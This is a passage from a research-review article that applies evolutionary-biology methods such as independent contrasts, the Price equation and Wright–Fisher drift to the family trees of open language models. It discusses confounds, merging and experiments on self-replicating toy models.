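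Felsenstein's solution, called phylogenetic independent contrasts, uses the tree to compare differences between relatives. The most direct version for a model tree is to compare siblings. If the fine-tunes of A that refuse less have more children than the fine-tunes of A that refuse more, the difference can't be due to A. Repeating the comparison in many families would give many separate pieces of evidence. An accurate tree is essential because a model attached to the wrong parent would be compared with the wrong siblings. Merges complicate this because a merged model belongs to several groups of siblings.

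Selection also requires that the trait vary among siblings and pass to their children. Model cards are unreliable evidence of behaviour, so a researcher would have to give parents and children the same requests and count refusals. Even then, both could have acquired the trait from training data, as in subliminal learning.

### Publicity, licence, size and missing models

How many children a model has depends heavily on whether developers have heard of it. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested whether users find the best models. They evaluated more than 2,000 models in four family trees and looked for "hidden gems", unpopular models that were in the top 1% on a task and outscored every popular model in the same tree.

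All four trees contained rarely downloaded models that outperformed the popular ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, a rarely downloaded fine-tune scored 96.0% on mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. In the Mistral-7B family, the best model scored 80.7% and the popular choice scored 40.6%. The models in each tree cost the same to run, so price does not explain why users overlooked the better ones. Picking the highest of hundreds of scores exaggerates the gains somewhat, because the top score is partly due to luck, but luck is unlikely to account for differences this large.

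A lack of information is a more likely reason. More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of the relevant strength. Across the whole site, 0.0015% of models received 95% of downloads. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) similarly found that popular models did not consistently outperform less popular ones and suggested that visibility may be part of the reason.

Both studies measured popularity rather than number of descendants, and a developer who fine-tunes a model may choose more carefully than someone who downloads it. Still, developers can't select for a trait they don't know about. An unadvertised trait could affect how many descendants a model has only indirectly, for example if developers tried several models and kept the one that worked best.

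A test would therefore have to compare models with similar publicity, which researchers could estimate from the publisher's earlier downloads and followers. Controlling for downloads of the model itself could hide the effect they are looking for, because a useful trait might attract developers by first attracting users.

Researchers also need to control for licence and size. A permissive licence allows more uses, and a small model takes less compute to fine-tune, so any other trait common in small or permissively licensed models could spread with them even if it gives no advantage itself. Licence and size can also be traits of interest, but researchers have to separate their effects from each other and from those of other traits.

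Missing models are harder to deal with. Companies fine-tune open models privately and never publish the results, so no reconstruction can include those children. A reconstruction may also miss some kinds of published children more often than others. If a trait attracts developers who change the weights heavily, a weight-based method could fail to link their models to the parent, and the trait would appear to reduce reproduction.

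Even with all these controls, an observational study could miss some other reason for a model's success, so an experiment would be more convincing. A developer could publish many pairs of models that differ in one trait, choose at random which version of each pair to promote more, and count the descendants of each.

### Has anyone run the test?

No published study appears to have tested for selection on a reconstructed tree of public language models. The closest studies each supply part of such a test.

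| Study | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Changes in recorded traits from parent to child | A comparison of traits with numbers of children |
| Cebrian | Inheritance of a vision-language tag and the success of its founders | A chance baseline and a test of why the founders succeeded |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Numbers of fine-tunes over time | Any inherited trait |
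| Kahana and colleagues | Performance and downloads within family trees | Numbers of descendants |

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) takes a different approach that comes close to detecting selection. It uses recorded links on Hugging Face to calculate whether a new model draws later development away from its predecessors or reinforces their line. This describes a model's influence on the tree, but not whether an inherited trait caused that influence.

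Much of the first step would take little work. The census already contains licences, tasks and numbers of children, so researchers could calculate the selection term for those traits without running any models. Studying behaviour would take more work, because someone would have to test thousands of parents and children.

### Populations with a known rule of selection

Some researchers have instead created populations in which they know every model's parent and control how parents are chosen. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with populations of tiny language models. In a Wright–Fisher population, the standard model in genetics, each member of a new generation has a parent chosen at random from the previous generation. With selection, fitter parents are more likely to be chosen.

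Because the researchers knew each model's fitness, they could calculate the expected change in the population's average error in each generation and how far chance should move the actual change from it. The observed changes fell within the predicted 95% range 96% of the time. Nobody has such a baseline for Hugging Face, where the chance that a developer will choose a given model is unknown.

In another experiment, the inherited trait was the share of program code with intact brackets in a model's training data. Selection favoured models that predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets. The average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. The paper warns that its assumptions are more plausible for such controlled populations than for commercial language models, where demand shifts and a model's success can depend on which other models are available.

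### Drift inside a lineage

A September 2026 paper by Gilestro applies the Wright–Fisher model to a different kind of sampling, in which each child model learns from a finite sample of its parent's output. Rare behaviours can then disappear even if every model has exactly one child. Gilestro calls this drift, but it affects which answers reach the child, not which models leave descendants, so it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

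Gilestro measures diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If each child learns from *n* samples, each generation loses on average 1/*n* of the remaining diversity. With 200 samples, about 61% remains after 100 generations. Adding *m* real examples to each generation's training data stops the decline at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of the real data's diversity, as long as most of the training data still comes from the parent. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95%, however large the rest of the training set is.

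Trained networks did not follow this pattern exactly. Networks that generated sequences spread probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly. A network that drew handwritten digits concentrated on the most common kinds, and after 15 generations it drew one kind instead of the original 30. Such consistent departures from the parent are transmission bias. Two lineages could therefore lose the same rare behaviour because they share an architecture, even if no developer selected against it.

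### Merging and selection over six generations

Merging also complicates the Price equation, because a child with several parents has to be divided among them. A researcher could credit each of two parents with half a child and compare the child's trait with the parents' average. But a merged model's abilities may not be close to that average. When Gilestro merged three small specialist models trained on easy tasks, the merged model scored 0.65 overall, while the best specialist scored 0.59. The equation would count this gain as transmission bias, although it came from combining the parents' skills.

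Gilestro also followed three lineages of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for six generations. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation, and by the end all three had learned the same six. Lineages that never merged reached an average accuracy of 0.796. Lineages that had to merge with one another every generation fell to 0.27, while those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66.

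Gilestro then added selection by replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after every generation. The population improved faster at first, but lineages that never merged finished at an accuracy of 0.804, almost the same as without selection. Every lineage was going to learn every skill anyway, so an early lead made little difference. The final accuracies alone would therefore show hardly any trace of the selection, even though it happened in every generation. A test on Hugging Face would likewise need data from several dates, because a single snapshot can miss selection whose effects have faded.

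### What happens to traits that nobody selects

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied very small models in a sandbox that recorded each model's parent. In a population of 100, the models that left the most working descendants gradually took over. The average share of a model's offspring that were exact copies of it rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations.

The complete record made it possible to find the cause. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations. Only 2 of 24 offspring of the original model were exact copies, compared with 12 of 21 after the first mutation and 21 of 25 after the second. The mutations therefore contributed to their carriers' success by helping them reproduce more accurately. In an earlier population, parents were chosen for speed alone, and a fast variant took over. It would have looked very successful by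 number of offspring, but those offspring could not reproduce, and the population ended one generation later.

Hintze also compared selected and unselected traits in separate lineages. In one lineage, selection favoured skill at a simple game, and its score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect selection. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, down from all 100.

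The loss of facts that Hintze describes as drift was at least partly transmission bias, because random errors are much more likely to damage a correct answer than to improve it, which gave the change a consistent direction. The experiment also had only one lineage for each kind of trait, so it can't show how much the results would vary.

Researchers could use populations like these to check a test before applying it to Hugging Face. They could hide the recorded parents, reconstruct the tree from the models' weights or answers, and see whether the test detected selection for the game and correctly found none for the facts.
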